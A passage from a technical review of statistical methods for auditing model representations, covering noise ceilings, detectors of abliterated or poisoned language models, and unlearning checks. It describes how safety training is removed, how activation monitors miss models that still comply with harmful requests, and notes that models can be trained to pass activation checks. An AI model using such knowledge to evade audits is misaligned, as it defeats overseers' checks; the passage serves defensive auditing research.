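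Estimating the reliabilities from different seeds makes their errors independent of the errors in the correlation. Li and Ni prove that the corrected correlation still has infinite mean squared error, even when both estimated reliabilities are positive, because the squared correction grows like 1 divided by the estimated reliability. Suppose the estimate has a 9 percent chance of falling between 0.01 and 0.1, a 0.9 percent chance of falling between 0.001 and 0.01, and so on. Each range is ten times less likely than the one before, but its squared corrections are about ten times larger, so it adds about the same amount to the average. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the average is infinite.

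The danger matters in practice only with few units or low reliability, because otherwise the estimate is rarely near zero. Capping impossible values at 1 keeps the error finite but still gives poor results. In Li and Ni's basic simulation, with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, the capped correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation.

Their own rule corrects only when the data can support it:

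1. If there are only two replicates, or if errors from the same run are strongly correlated, calculate the raw correlation from different seeds for the two measurements.
2. Test whether each reliability is above zero, at the 10 percent level. If either test fails, report the raw correlation and say that it is uncorrected.
3. If both pass, divide by the upper confidence limits of the reliabilities instead of the estimates. This makes the correction smaller and so more cautious. Cut off the result at 1 or -1.
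4. If the noise depends strongly on the size of the score, calculate a second upper limit by resampling the units, and use the larger of the two.

In the basic simulation, the rule made no correction in 87 percent of runs and did about as well as the raw correlation. With 500 units, it made no correction in 12 percent of runs, and its error was 0.048, less than half the raw correlation's 0.105. Li and Ni note that another method did better when the true correlation was high.

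On all 50,000 training images, where the reliabilities were clearly above zero, the rule raised the correlation between the two difficulty scores from 0.64 to 0.88. The choice of seeds mattered here because the scores' errors had a correlation of 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. In a simulation, an error correlation of about that size raised the corrected value by 0.15.

When an auditor corrects the similarity of two RDMs, each pair of conditions is one unit of the sample. Three conditions give three distances, far too few to estimate a reliability. Forty conditions give 780, but distances that share a condition have correlated errors, so the test in step 2 would overestimate how informative the sample is. Li and Ni did not test their rule on RDMs. An auditor who wants to try it should at least check it on simulated distances that share conditions in the same way.

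Vicidomini always reports the corrected value next to the raw one, and treats a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the assumptions have failed. A chart can show the ceiling without dividing scores by it. For example, *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, which compares audio networks with brain scans, plots the lower bound of the ceiling next to the raw correlations.

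### When the ceiling moves

Even a well-estimated ceiling can mislead if it changes between the two things being compared. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, showed this with scalp recordings from 19 people who imagined five kinds of movement. They trained a network to recognise the movements and penalised it for representing them differently across people. They then measured both the lower noise ceiling and the agreement between people's RDMs, using people the network had not seen in training.

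| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.153 | 0.135 |
| Lower noise ceiling | 0.326 | 0.252 |
| Gap between the two | 0.173 | 0.116 |
| Agreement as a share of the ceiling | 47% | 54% |

The gap narrowed by a third only because the ceiling fell; agreement did not rise. Dividing by the ceiling would also have wrongly suggested that agreement had improved. The figures are averages over three training seeds, and without the penalty the ceiling ranged from 0.252 to 0.456 across seeds, so the experiment can't establish that the penalty lowered the ceiling. It does show that a shrinking gap is not by itself evidence of growing agreement.

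The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. The agreement compares one person with another, while the lower bound of the ceiling compares one person with the average of the other 18, which is less noisy. In the original recordings, before any network training, the agreement was 0.181 and the lower bound was 0.423. If all 19 people had the same true RDM and equally noisy data, an agreement of 0.181 would give a lower bound of about 0.38. So around 0.20 of the 0.24 gap would exist even if people didn't really differ. Notaro and colleagues acknowledge that the expected gap is above zero and don't interpret its size.

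The measure failed in the opposite direction in a simulation of twelve artificial "people" whose arrangements had a known true agreement of 0.30. A flexible method of aligning their data raised the measured agreement from 0.461 to 0.837 and the ceiling from 0.626 to 0.898. The gap between the two shrank from 0.165 to 0.061, so the most exaggerated score had the smallest gap.

A falling ceiling is the more dangerous case for a safety audit, because losing a distinction lowers reliability. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks all the distances between conditions while the noise stays the same. The two halves of the "after" data now agree poorly, and reliability drops from 0.95 to 0.30. The before-and-after similarity is only 0.48, but the ceiling is √(0.95 × 0.30), or 0.53, and dividing by it gives 0.90. The auditor could conclude that the representation is nearly intact. The relative positions of the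 conditions may be similar, but that drop in reliability means the squared distances have shrunk by about 85 percent.

The auditor should therefore report the raw similarity, both reliabilities and the ceiling together, each with an interval, alongside the distances. The auditor can get the intervals by resampling topics within each half and recalculating everything each time, which also shows how much the score and its ceiling vary together. Ceilings can be very uncertain. In Notaro and colleagues' best dataset, the lower ceiling was 0.423, with a 95 percent interval from 0.297 to 0.573. In another, with ten people and four movements, the crossnobis version of the lower ceiling was -0.051. Four conditions give only six distances, and an auditor with so few would do better to report each distance with its own interval than to reduce them to a similarity score.

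## Checking whether fine-tuning has altered safety-relevant representations

No published study appears to have checked a fine-tuned language model with crossnobis distances, a noise ceiling and a benign-change baseline together. Safety researchers use Mahalanobis distance mostly to judge single prompts. The filter in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) stores the average activations of safe and unsafe prompts with one shared covariance, and flags any new prompt that is far from both averages. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tried a Mahalanobis score in a detector that looks for activations unlike those of safe prompts. It did not beat the detector's existing score on any of six language models, and on GPT-oss its AUROC was 0.577, compared with 0.818 for the existing score. The Mahalanobis version needed a separate covariance matrix for each cluster of safe prompts, so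 poor covariance estimates may have hurt its performance.

Four audits from 2026 do compare whole models, and each deals with part of the noise problem.

### Google's AMS scanner

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safety training and publish the result. In April 2026 Google released AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner) to detect models altered this way. *Introducing AMS* (2026) presents it as an alternative to behavioural testing, which is slow and can't cover every kind of harm. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds because the model processes prompts without generating answers.

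PyPI's *AMS*, the tool's page on the main index of Python packages, describes the calculation. For each concept, such as harmful content, AMS runs 16 pairs of contrasting prompts and subtracts one class's average activation from the other's to get a direction. It then finds each prompt's position along that direction and calculates

separation = (average position of one class − average position of the other) / pooled standard deviation.

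A model passes if its result is above 3.5 standard deviations (σ), gets a warning between 2.0σ and 3.5σ, and counts as critical below 2.0σ.

AMS therefore normalizes for noise, but only along one direction, so it can't find combinations of units in which shared noise cancels. In the earlier example with two correlated units, the difference (2, -1) had a squared Mahalanobis distance of 10, or a separation of 3.2, whereas the AMS formula gives 1.5.

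The first results came from the April preprint *AMS* (2026), which covered 14 model configurations. All four instruction-tuned models scored between 3.8σ and 8.4σ, while three "uncensored" models scored between 1.1σ and 1.3σ. A Llama model without any safety training scored 0.69σ. Another Llama model scored 3.33σ after abliteration, a weight edit that removes a direction associated with refusing. According to the PyPI page, the threshold was set at 3.5σ because that value passes every instruction-tuned model and catches the abliterated one, so these models could not also be used to test it.

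A later version, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), is more cautious. It classified each of the 14 configurations using thresholds set on the other 13, and got 10 right (71 percent). With so few configurations, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42 to 92 percent. The paper also gives bootstrap intervals for the separations, and their median width is 3.4σ, while the whole warning band is only 1.5σ wide. A model that scored 4.5σ, with a 3.4σ interval centred on its score, could have a true separation anywhere from 2.8σ to 6.2σ.

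### What would make the AMS score more reliable

Crossvalidation would not narrow those intervals much. For Gaussian data, the variance of a separation s measured along a fixed direction is approximately

2/n + s²/(4n),

where n is the number of prompts per class. With 16 pairs and a separation of 5, this is 0.125 + 0.39, which gives an interval about 2.8σ wide. Three quarters of the variance comes from the second term, which is the error in estimating the standard deviation from only 32 prompts. Quadrupling the number of pairs to 64 would halve the width to 1.4σ. Keeping the 16 pairs and estimating the standard deviation from a large set of calibration prompts would narrow it by about as much.

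The PyPI page describes no separate prompts for scoring, so AMS appears to fit the direction and measure the separation on the same 16 pairs. This inflates the score in the same way as a plug-in distance, and cross-validation would help with the bias. The table shows roughly what three procedures would give with 16 pairs if activations varied equally along 100 independent directions and the true separation were 5σ.

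| Procedure | True separation 5σ | True separation zero |
|---|---|---|
| Fit and score on the same 16 pairs | 6.1σ | 3.5σ |
| Fit on 8 pairs, score on the other 8 | 3.5σ | 0σ |
| Crossnobis, with the noise covariance known | 25 (squared) | 0 (squared) |

The crossnobis distance avoids two problems with fitting a direction and scoring how well it separates the classes. Scoring the direction on the same pairs used to fit it would put a model with no separation right at the pass mark. Holding out half the pairs fixes this, but a direction fitted on eight pairs points partly the wrong way, so the score is too low when the classes really differ.

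The inflation in AMS is probably smaller than in this example, because the Llama model without safety training scored only 0.69σ. It could still be larger in another model.

The choice of layer also matters. PyPI's page describes reading the "optimal layer", typically 40 to 80 percent of the way through the model, while Google gives 35 to 40 percent. If the tool picks the layer with the largest separation in each model, that selection further inflates the measured separation.

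The most useful addition would be a measurement of the original model on the same prompts. *AASE* (2026), which describes the method behind AMS, reports separations of 7.2σ for Gemma-2-9B and 4.3σ for the smaller Gemma-2-2B, neither of which had been tampered with. If fine-tuning reduced the larger model's separation to 4.3σ, the model would still pass despite losing 64 percent of the squared distance. Comparing its score with the original model's would reveal the loss.

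AMS has an optional second check, Tier 2, which compares a model's directions with those of the original model and requires a cosine similarity above 0.7. The later AMS paper reports an abliterated Gemma-2-9B with a separation of 4.54σ and a cosine similarity of 0.84, and says that Tier 2 can catch this kind of edit. But the edited model would pass Tier 2 at the documented cut-off of 0.7.

A suitable cut-off also depends on the number of prompts. In the example with 100 directions, two independent batches of 16 pairs would give directions with a cosine of about 0.67, even if the model had not changed. AMS avoids most of this drop in cosine by giving both models the same prompts. The cosines of several harmless fine-tunes would show where to set the cut-off.

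### An audit of removed refusals

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, compares every suspect checkpoint with a trusted original. The audit uses 500 harmful prompts, each matched with a harmless one that has a similar topic and begins with the same verb. At each layer in the middle third of the original model, Hurtado computes the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. The activation gap is then

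ρ = (suspect's harmful-minus-harmless difference along these directions) / (the original's difference along them),

averaged over layers before dividing. It is near 1 if the distinction is intact and near 0 if it has gone. A second signal comes from the weights. It measures how far a single pattern dominates the difference between the suspect's weights and the original's, as it would after a narrow edit.

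With one workstation, Hurtado fully processed only 71 of the registry's 273 checkpoints. The evaluation compared the 57 uncensored models among them with a separate set of 37 harmless edits, mostly ordinary fine-tunes and merges of several models. The two signals together separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.95 (95 percent interval 0.90 to 0.98), compared with 0.84 for the activation gap alone and 0.90 for the weights alone. Hurtado also set the threshold on all model families but one and tested it on the family left out. In that test, the audit flagged 90 percent of the uncensored models and 11 percent of the harmless edits, for a balanced accuracy of 0.89.

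Hurtado ran AMS on the same checkpoints. The Tier 2 in this comparison measured σ relative to the original model's, instead of comparing directions.

| Method, tested on left-out families | Uncensored models caught | Harmless edits flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMS Tier 1, no reference | 35% | 6% | 0.65 |
| AMS Tier 2, with reference | 42% | 20% | 0.61 |
| Activation gap alone | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
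| Activation gap and weights | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |

Hurtado credits the trusted reference with raising detection from 35 to 83 percent. But false alarms also rose, and adding a reference to AMS did not improve its balanced accuracy. Unlike AMS, the activation gap also uses 500 prompt pairs rather than 16, averages over many layers, and takes its direction from the original model only. Any of these differences could explain part of its advantage.

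With 500 pairs, crossvalidation would hardly matter, because the inflation in the example with 100 noise directions would be only 0.4 on a squared distance of 25. The activation gap is in raw units, so shrinking all the activations could also lower it. Hurtado checked this in abliterated models from two families by scaling every activation to the same length. This raised the range of gaps from 0.04–0.24 to 0.07–0.32, so most of the loss was not due to shrinkage.

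The published intervals come from resampling checkpoints, so they describe how well the audit would work on other checkpoints like these, not how precisely it measured any one of them. An auditor judging a single checkpoint should resample the 500 prompt pairs and recalculate ρ each time. The published intervals may also be too narrow, because many of the checkpoints descend from the same few base models and aren't independent.

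The 37 harmless edits serve as a benign-change baseline, which AMS lacks. They include no models trained to refuse more. In a separate test, one such model got the maximum score on the weight signal, so Hurtado warns that the false alarm rate is optimistic for such models. The method also depends on having a genuine original model, and Hurtado recommends using one that its publisher has cryptographically signed.

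### Contaminated training data

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, looks for a smaller change in a model fine-tuned on medical questions, where a small share of the training answers contain harmful advice. The auditor has the model from before and after fine-tuning but doesn't know what harm to look for, so the prompts have no labels.

For each of 10 to 30 prompts, CANARY subtracts the original activation from the fine-tuned one and passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder. It removes features that mostly reflect writing style, then squares the remaining values and adds them up to get a score. As a baseline for benign change, the auditor uses scores from a clean fine-tune, trained on the same subject without the harmful answers.

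In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the main test model, the scores separated contaminated from clean training with an AUROC of 1.000, even when only 1 percent of the examples were harmful. A method that looked for harm in generated text detected nothing when less than 7.5 percent were harmful. Parekh's two controls at matched rates, a harmless legal persona and random tokens, both gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so CANARY does not react to just any change in the training data.

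Parekh derives a detection limit of about 0.3 percent contamination from a formula that assumes the score rises in proportion to the share of harmful examples. But the effect size was 3.28 standard deviations at 1 percent and 3.67 at 20 percent, whereas a proportional effect would have grown twentyfold. The effect may level off early, or something other than the amount of harmful data may distinguish the contaminated runs from the clean ones. Either way, the formula is unreliable for smaller amounts.

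The method also worked less well on SmolLM2-1.7B, with an AUROC of about 0.82 at 5 percent contamination. Parekh attributes this to a noisier clean baseline, with a standard deviation of 578 compared with 0.59 for Qwen. These figures are in each model's raw squared units, so some of the thousandfold difference could be because SmolLM2 has larger activations. Whitening would put the two models on a common scale. All four models had about 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, and Parekh says the most important next step is to test models with 70 billion or more.

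Squaring each prompt's shift also mixes shifts in a common direction with shifts that scatter the prompts. Suppose fine-tuning moves half the prompts by +3 along some feature and the other half by -3. Every prompt scores 9, but the average activation hasn't moved, so a crossvalidated mean shift would be zero on average. Reporting both measures would let the auditor distinguish the two kinds of change.

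Parekh raises an alarm when a score is more than two standard deviations above the clean average, and says this keeps false alarms below 2.5 percent. That holds only if clean scores follow a normal distribution and the standard deviation describes the spread between separate clean fine-tunes. An auditor can measure that spread only by running many clean fine-tunes of the model.

### Words that signal danger

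Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, measure how well a model distinguishes dangerous prompts from safe ones before it begins to answer. They use a read-out that estimates which vocabulary words an activation makes available for later output. At each layer, they take the top 100 words at the last prompt position and count those on a fixed list of 170 safety words, such as those about risk or illegality, then add the counts across layers. Their score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a random dangerous prompt has a higher total than a random safe one.

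The 320 safe prompts were harmless requests with alarming wording, and the 313 dangerous ones were clearly forbidden requests. Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.973, with an interval of 0.961 to 0.983 from resampling prompts. If the scores are Gaussian, this corresponds to a separation of 2.7, which is low enough that most changes would show up in the AUC. A version of the model with its refusal direction removed had an AUC of 0.593.

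Prosvirnin and colleagues also compared each model with compressed versions of itself. Storing the weights in 8 bits changed SafetyAUC by at most 0.011. Storing them in 4 bits lowered it from 0.895 to 0.854 in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. If the scores are Gaussian, that is a 29 percent drop in squared separation. Google, by contrast, found that compressing other models to 8 or 4 bits changed AMS separations by less than 5 percent. Prosvirnin and colleagues report the changes in SafetyAUC without confidence intervals, which a paired bootstrap would supply with little extra computation.

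The study includes no harmless fine-tunes, so it has no baseline for benign changes. The authors reject any universal pass mark and say that passing the test does not certify a model as safe.

The four audits differ most in what they compare a model with and in what their intervals describe:

| Audit | Reference | What the intervals describe | Most useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMS scanner | Fixed thresholds, with the original model optional | The separation in one model | The original model's score on the same prompts |
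| Hurtado | Trusted original and 37 harmless edits | Accuracy on other checkpoints | An interval for each checkpoint |
| Parekh | Trusted original and clean fine-tunes | Separation of contaminated from clean training, over several seeds | More clean fine-tunes, and distances in units of noise |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | The same model at full precision | One model's score on other prompts | Paired intervals and harmless fine-tunes |

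### Different measures find different changes

Fine-tuning can leave a strong trace in a model's activations that a harmful-versus-harmless distance does not capture. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or bad medical advice. The paper compared each with the original model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the activation difference at each of the first five token positions. An AI agent that saw both words and generated text derived from these averages identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only question the models succeeded for 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions.

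A shift that appears on unrelated text is mostly the same for all inputs, so the mean shift would detect it but the relative shift might not. The auditor would then need to find out what the shift represents, because customer-service training would probably also cause one, related to refunds and deliveries.

These traces are unusually easy to find. When the researchers added one unrelated text for every ten training documents, the traces weakened substantially, and when they mixed the two in equal amounts, the agent mostly failed. Ordinary chat training on varied material left little or no detectable trace. A method that works on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore fail on a commercial model, so finding no trace there offers little reassurance.

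Cosine similarity between activations can also stay high when a model's sparse-autoencoder features change considerably. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* compared Gemma 3 1B's activations before and after training on each of four tasks, and their cosine similarity was always at least 0.960. At layer 22, after training on logical inference, the cosine was 0.960 between the raw activations but only 0.557 between the lists of sparse-autoencoder features. After training to refuse harmful requests, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707.

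The raw cosine between activations before and after fine-tuning can stay high even when the model loses a distinction, because activations share a large common component. Suppose the average activation is (10, 1) for harmful prompts and (10, -1) for harmless ones, and fine-tuning moves both to (10, 0). Each average still has a cosine of 0.995 with its old position, although the squared distance between the classes has fallen from 4 to 0.

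Sparse features can exaggerate a change. The autoencoders that compute them set a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and the input drops from 1.01 to 0.99, a 2 percent change turns the feature off. The autoencoder also learned its features from the original model and may describe the fine-tuned one less well. So a cosine of 0.557 does not mean that nearly half of the representation has changed. The study trained only one model per task, so it could not compare the changes with the variation between seeds. Training on mathematics lowered the feature similarity to 0.708, practically the same as safety training did, so a drop in similarity is little evidence about safety by itself.

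An auditor who wants to check whether fine-tuning has preserved a specific distinction between conditions should start with the distance between the model's representations of those conditions. Sparse features and average differences on unrelated text are more useful for finding changes that nobody thought to test.

### When the geometry stays and the behaviour changes

The most serious objection to all these audits is that a model can still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally while becoming willing to help with both. In the April preprint of *AMS*, a model called DarkIdol, labelled uncensored, unexpectedly passed. *AMS* suggested that either the label was wrong or the training had preserved the activation geometry. The later version confirmed the second explanation. DarkIdol complied with 97 percent of harmful requests, even though it had a separation of 5.45σ and its direction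 matched the original model's. More prompts or a better noise estimate would not have caught the problem, because the internal distinction was still there.

Across all 14 AMS configurations, models with a larger separation tended to comply less, with a correlation of -0.546 (approximate 95 percent interval -0.83 to -0.02). Separation accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was weaker, at -0.423, and not significant. Noise explains some of the scatter, since each compliance rate came from 20 prompts and the separations were also imprecise, but DarkIdol shows that it doesn't explain all of it.

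A model may detect harm and determine whether to refuse in different parts of its computation. Hurtado cites earlier work that found a separate direction for each. Some reasoning models determine whether to refuse while generating their reasoning, after the last prompt token, and Hurtado's activation gap misses changes at those later positions. Measuring activations there, on a fixed text, might help detect them.

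Behavioural scores can mislead too. Qwen3-SafeRL-4B, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, had almost the same SafetyAUC as the original (0.976 compared with 0.973), but an automatic grader classified 34.5 percent of its answers to dangerous prompts as harmful, compared with 4.8 percent for the original. Prosvirnin and colleagues think errors by the grader may partly explain the difference. SafeRL typically answers that the request is illegal and then offers a safe alternative, which the grader may misclassify as help. Checking this requires reading a sample of the answers.

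A model that passes both kinds of test is a harder case. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built three such models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters each. On direct harmful requests, the models were at least as safe as the originals. A probe trained on the originals' activations separated refusals from compliant answers with an AUROC of about 1.0 in both the original and altered models. But when the researchers slightly disturbed the activations at one middle layer, in a direction chosen to cause harm, the altered models complied with 54 to 86 percent of harmful requests, compared with 3 to 48 percent for the originals. With random disturbances, the compliance rate was at most 12 percent.

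Their result shows that such models can exist, but not that they are common. The researchers ran the same tests on five released models, one of which was already unsafe. Of the other four, only Qwen2.5-7B was significantly more sensitive to the harmful direction than to a random one, complying with 16 of 60 requests for the harmful direction and 8 for the random one.

The experiment also doesn't fully test distance-based audits. The probe was at its ceiling and read activations from the answers. Jiang and colleagues found that at the last prompt token, before the answer began, the altered models' middle-layer activations had moved toward those of an openly harmful model. A crossvalidated mean shift at that position might have detected the movement. The auditor would still have needed harmless fine-tunes to tell whether the movement was unusual, and an intervention to learn whether it was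 dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that the distances track behaviour when an edit targets refusal directly. Hurtado removed the usual refusal direction from a model, which reduced the activation gap to about zero and made 75 percent of its answers unsafe. Removing a perpendicular direction left the gap at 0.99, and the model continued to refuse. However, the distance did not reflect the change in behaviour in DarkIdol, and an auditor usually doesn't know which kind of change a checkpoint has undergone.

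Activation measurements are therefore one line of evidence, and an auditor should also run behavioural tests on the same checkpoints. If the distance has fallen but the answers look the same, the auditor can test harder and less familiar prompts, where a weaker distinction is more likely to matter. If the distance is stable but the model has begun to comply, the auditor should base the verdict on the behaviour. If neither has changed, the auditor can make small interventions at a few middle layers, with random ones of the same size as a control, to see whether the safe behaviour is easy to disrupt. People with full control of a model can also train it to pass activation checks, so a reassuring distance is weaker evidence when the supplier has a motive to hide something.

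## Checking whether unlearning has removed a representation

In the audits so far, a lost distinction was a warning sign, but unlearning is meant to produce one. When a developer trains a model to forget how to attack computer networks, that knowledge can be "gone" in three different senses.

| Claim | What to compare | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer outputs the knowledge | Answers about the forgotten material and about everything else, before and after | The original model, plus a retrained one if the right score isn't obvious |
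| Its activations no longer distinguish the material | A crossvalidated distance inside the unlearned model, against a margin set in advance | None |
| It resembles a model never trained on the material | The unlearned model with retrained models, and retrained models with each other | Several models retrained without the material |

For the claim about activations, the two conditions could be correct and subtly wrong versions of the same statements about network attacks.

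Matching outputs don't establish that unlearning has removed a representation. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that two networks can have identical outputs and different activations. Suppose the output layer reads only unit 1. For forgotten images, a retrained network's activation is (3, 0) and an unlearned network's is (3, 5), while their activations are the same for all other images. The two networks then have the same outputs on every image, but a probe that reads unit 2 of the unlearned network can pick out the forgotten ones.

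### What a never-trained model still distinguishes

Gao, Unal and colleagues (*An Illusion of Unlearning?*, 2026) looked for such leftovers in image classifiers. They made networks forget one class of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, datasets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Then they trained a linear probe on each network's last-layer features, using labels for every class, including the forgotten one. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class.

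| Network | Own output, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 94% | 75% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77% | 85% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0% | 92% | 79% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 0% | 67% | 67% |

The random-label method trains the network to assign arbitrary labels to the images it should forget. On CIFAR-10, this stopped the network from predicting the forgotten class at all, but the probe recovered nearly all the original accuracy. Gao and colleagues explain that the features still separate the class, but the output layer's weights for that class no longer match them. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) checks for the same problem with fewer labels by averaging a few forgotten examples and testing whether others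 fall close to that average.

Even in the retrained networks, which had never trained on the class, the probe identified 77 percent of its images in CIFAR-10 and 85 percent in CIFAR-100. Features that a network learns for other classes, such as wheels or fur, presumably help identify a new class too. Similarly, a language model that had never read about network attacks could use its general knowledge of computers to tell some correct statements about such attacks from wrong ones.

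Zero separation is a stricter standard than "as if never trained", and a model can overshoot the second standard. NegGrad+, which raises the network's error on the forgotten images while training it on the rest, left the class less separable than retraining did. An auditor who saw only the 67 percent figure would conclude that the network still remembered the class.

Auditors also have to measure the baseline with their own procedure, because it varies between studies. In Yong and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a probe recovered 45 percent of the forgotten class from a retrained network, compared with 77 percent in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

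### Unlearned and retrained networks side by side

Yong and colleagues trained ten networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10 with one class removed, and an eleventh as a control. They applied seven unlearning methods to a network trained on the full dataset. For each resulting network, they used images of the forgotten class to calculate its average CKA with the ten networks trained without that class. They also fine-tuned the networks on five images of the class and counted the epochs (passes through those images) until test accuracy on the class reached 90 percent.

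| Network | Own output, forgotten class | CKA with retrained networks | Probe, forgotten class | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 0.58 | 98% | |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.80 | 45% | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 46% | 4–5 |
| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 70% | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0% | 0.63 | 70% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | 75% | Never, in 3 runs |

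The CKA between pairs of retrained networks ranged from 0.777 to 0.836. This range serves as a noise ceiling because it gives the agreement to expect between networks that differ only in their training run. Because they had only ten retrained networks, Yong and colleagues resampled them 10,000 times and recalculated the range each time. They counted a network as detectably different if it fell outside the range in at least 95 percent of the resamples. All seven unlearned networks met this criterion, and the control did not. A network inside the range would have shown no detectable difference, but Yong and colleagues stress that this does not certify that it has forgotten.

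Which method worked best depends on the measure. SCRUB is almost indistinguishable from retraining according to the probe, but according to CKA it is further from the retrained networks than the original network was. This is partly because CKA subtracts the average activation before comparing networks. When every image comes from the forgotten class, the score therefore depends on how those images are arranged among themselves, not on how far they are from other classes.

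CKA also predicted relearning poorly. Amnesiac had by far the lowest CKA in the table and never relearned the class, while POUR-D had the highest among the unlearned networks and relearned it faster than SSD. SCRUB took 4 or 5 epochs, but this is weak evidence of relearning, because by then it misclassified every image of the other classes, as it would if it had begun to label everything as the forgotten class. Still, SSD and POUR-D relearned the class sooner than any retrained network, while keeping more of their accuracy on the other classes.

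The ten-network calibration covers one layer of one small network design. Yong and colleagues also compared four layers. In the first three, CKA was about 0.9 even for the original network, and the methods differed clearly only in the last. They used a single retrained reference for this comparison and call the result qualitative. The same applies to their tests on other datasets and larger networks, where the mismatch also appeared.

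The CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. If they all started from the same pretrained weights, the range reflects the variation between fine-tuning runs. Networks trained from different random weights would probably have been less similar, and some of the unlearned networks might have passed with the resulting wider range.

### When a mismatch isn't a failure

Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, come to a more relaxed conclusion about resemblance. Vision transformers are image models with the same basic design as language models. Zhao and colleagues removed 3,000 individual training images instead of a whole class, and scored each method by

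ToW = (1 − gap on forgotten images) × (1 − gap on retained images) × (1 − gap on test images),

where each gap is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model. Gaps of 5, 1 and 1 percentage points give 0.93. NegGrad+ reached that score on one model, averaged over three runs, compared with 0.62 for the original model. The target for forgotten images was not zero, because the retrained model still classified about 69 percent of them correctly. A model that got all of them wrong would have scored badly.

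Some methods succeeded by this standard. But when Zhao and colleagues compared activations layer by layer with CKA, the unlearned models were not necessarily closer to the retrained model than the original model was. They conclude that unlearning can succeed without reproducing a retrained model's internal representations.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Zhao and colleagues define success by outputs, while Yong and colleagues also require similar internal representations. Zhao and colleagues do not report the CKA between two retrained models, so readers can't tell whether the unlearned models' mismatch is larger than ordinary variation between training runs. Matching outputs may be enough for a developer who has to show that a model behaves as if it had never seen certain photographs, but they are not enough for hazardous knowledge in a model that anyone can download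 and fine-tune.

Studies of larger models usually have no retrained reference. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) made vision-language models unlearn harmful answers. They used debiased CKA to compare each model before and after unlearning, on 100 samples from each of four categories: harmful text, harmful images, safe text and safe images. In one model, LLaVA, unlearning from text alone cut the success rate of image-based attacks from 86 to 1 percent. Yet the CKA for harmful images was 0.95, so their representation had hardly changed. Balaji and colleagues think unlearning moved a decision boundary near the output and left the representations in place.

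The result is a clear reason not to infer erasure from behaviour. It is weaker evidence that LLaVA still distinguishes harmful images from safe ones, because CKA within one category doesn't measure that. Comparing the crossvalidated distance between harmful and safe images before and after unlearning would have tested it directly.

### Traces of a forgotten language

The study closest to the neuroscience design is *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which investigates why people adopted abroad as young children keep traces of a birth language they can no longer speak. The researchers trained speech recognition models on one language, such as German, then switched abruptly to another, such as French. Within 4,000 updates after the switch, a model trained first on German had practically lost the language. Its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word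 had fallen to 25.9 percent, compared with 25.4 percent when the audio was randomly shuffled.

Plantinga and colleagues then played 500 unused German clips to each model and compared the models layer by layer with RSA. Two sets of comparisons fixed the scale:

- The ceiling was the agreement between models trained separately on the same language, from different seeds.
- The floor was the agreement between German-only models and models that had never heard German.

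Agreement between the German-then-French models and the German-only models was above the floor. In the lowest four of twelve layers, the excess agreement settled at 8.3 percent (95 percent interval 2.9 to 13.7), apparently as a share of the distance from floor to ceiling. In the higher layers it was close to zero.

In a control group, models that had learned English before French and had never heard German showed an excess of 6.3 percent (2.4 to 10.2). Much of the trace may therefore come from sounds that German and English share. Plantinga and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity scores alone can't show whether the trace is specific to German or comes from these shared sounds.

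Relearning speed distinguished the models better. Models that had once known German reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than French-only models, and in 12.8 percent fewer (10.9 to 14.8) than the English-then-French controls. Plantinga and colleagues also exchanged groups of layers between models, and exchanging the lowest layers reduced this advantage most.

An unlearning audit could copy this design, with the original model in place of the German-only models and retrained models in place of those that had never been trained on German. The floor would then show how much any competent model resembles the original, so that the auditor doesn't mistake general knowledge for a trace of what was unlearned. The study did not correct its similarity scores for noise, but it computed the floor and ceiling from the same clips, which should remove much of the bias from the comparison.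 The main difference is that these models forgot through disuse, whereas an unlearning method directly targets what it is meant to remove.

### A test for erasure

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model no longer separates correct from wrong statements about network attacks, and has decided beforehand to count the distinction as erased if the squared distance is below 0.5. After unlearning, the crossnobis estimate is 0.1, with a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of 0.7.

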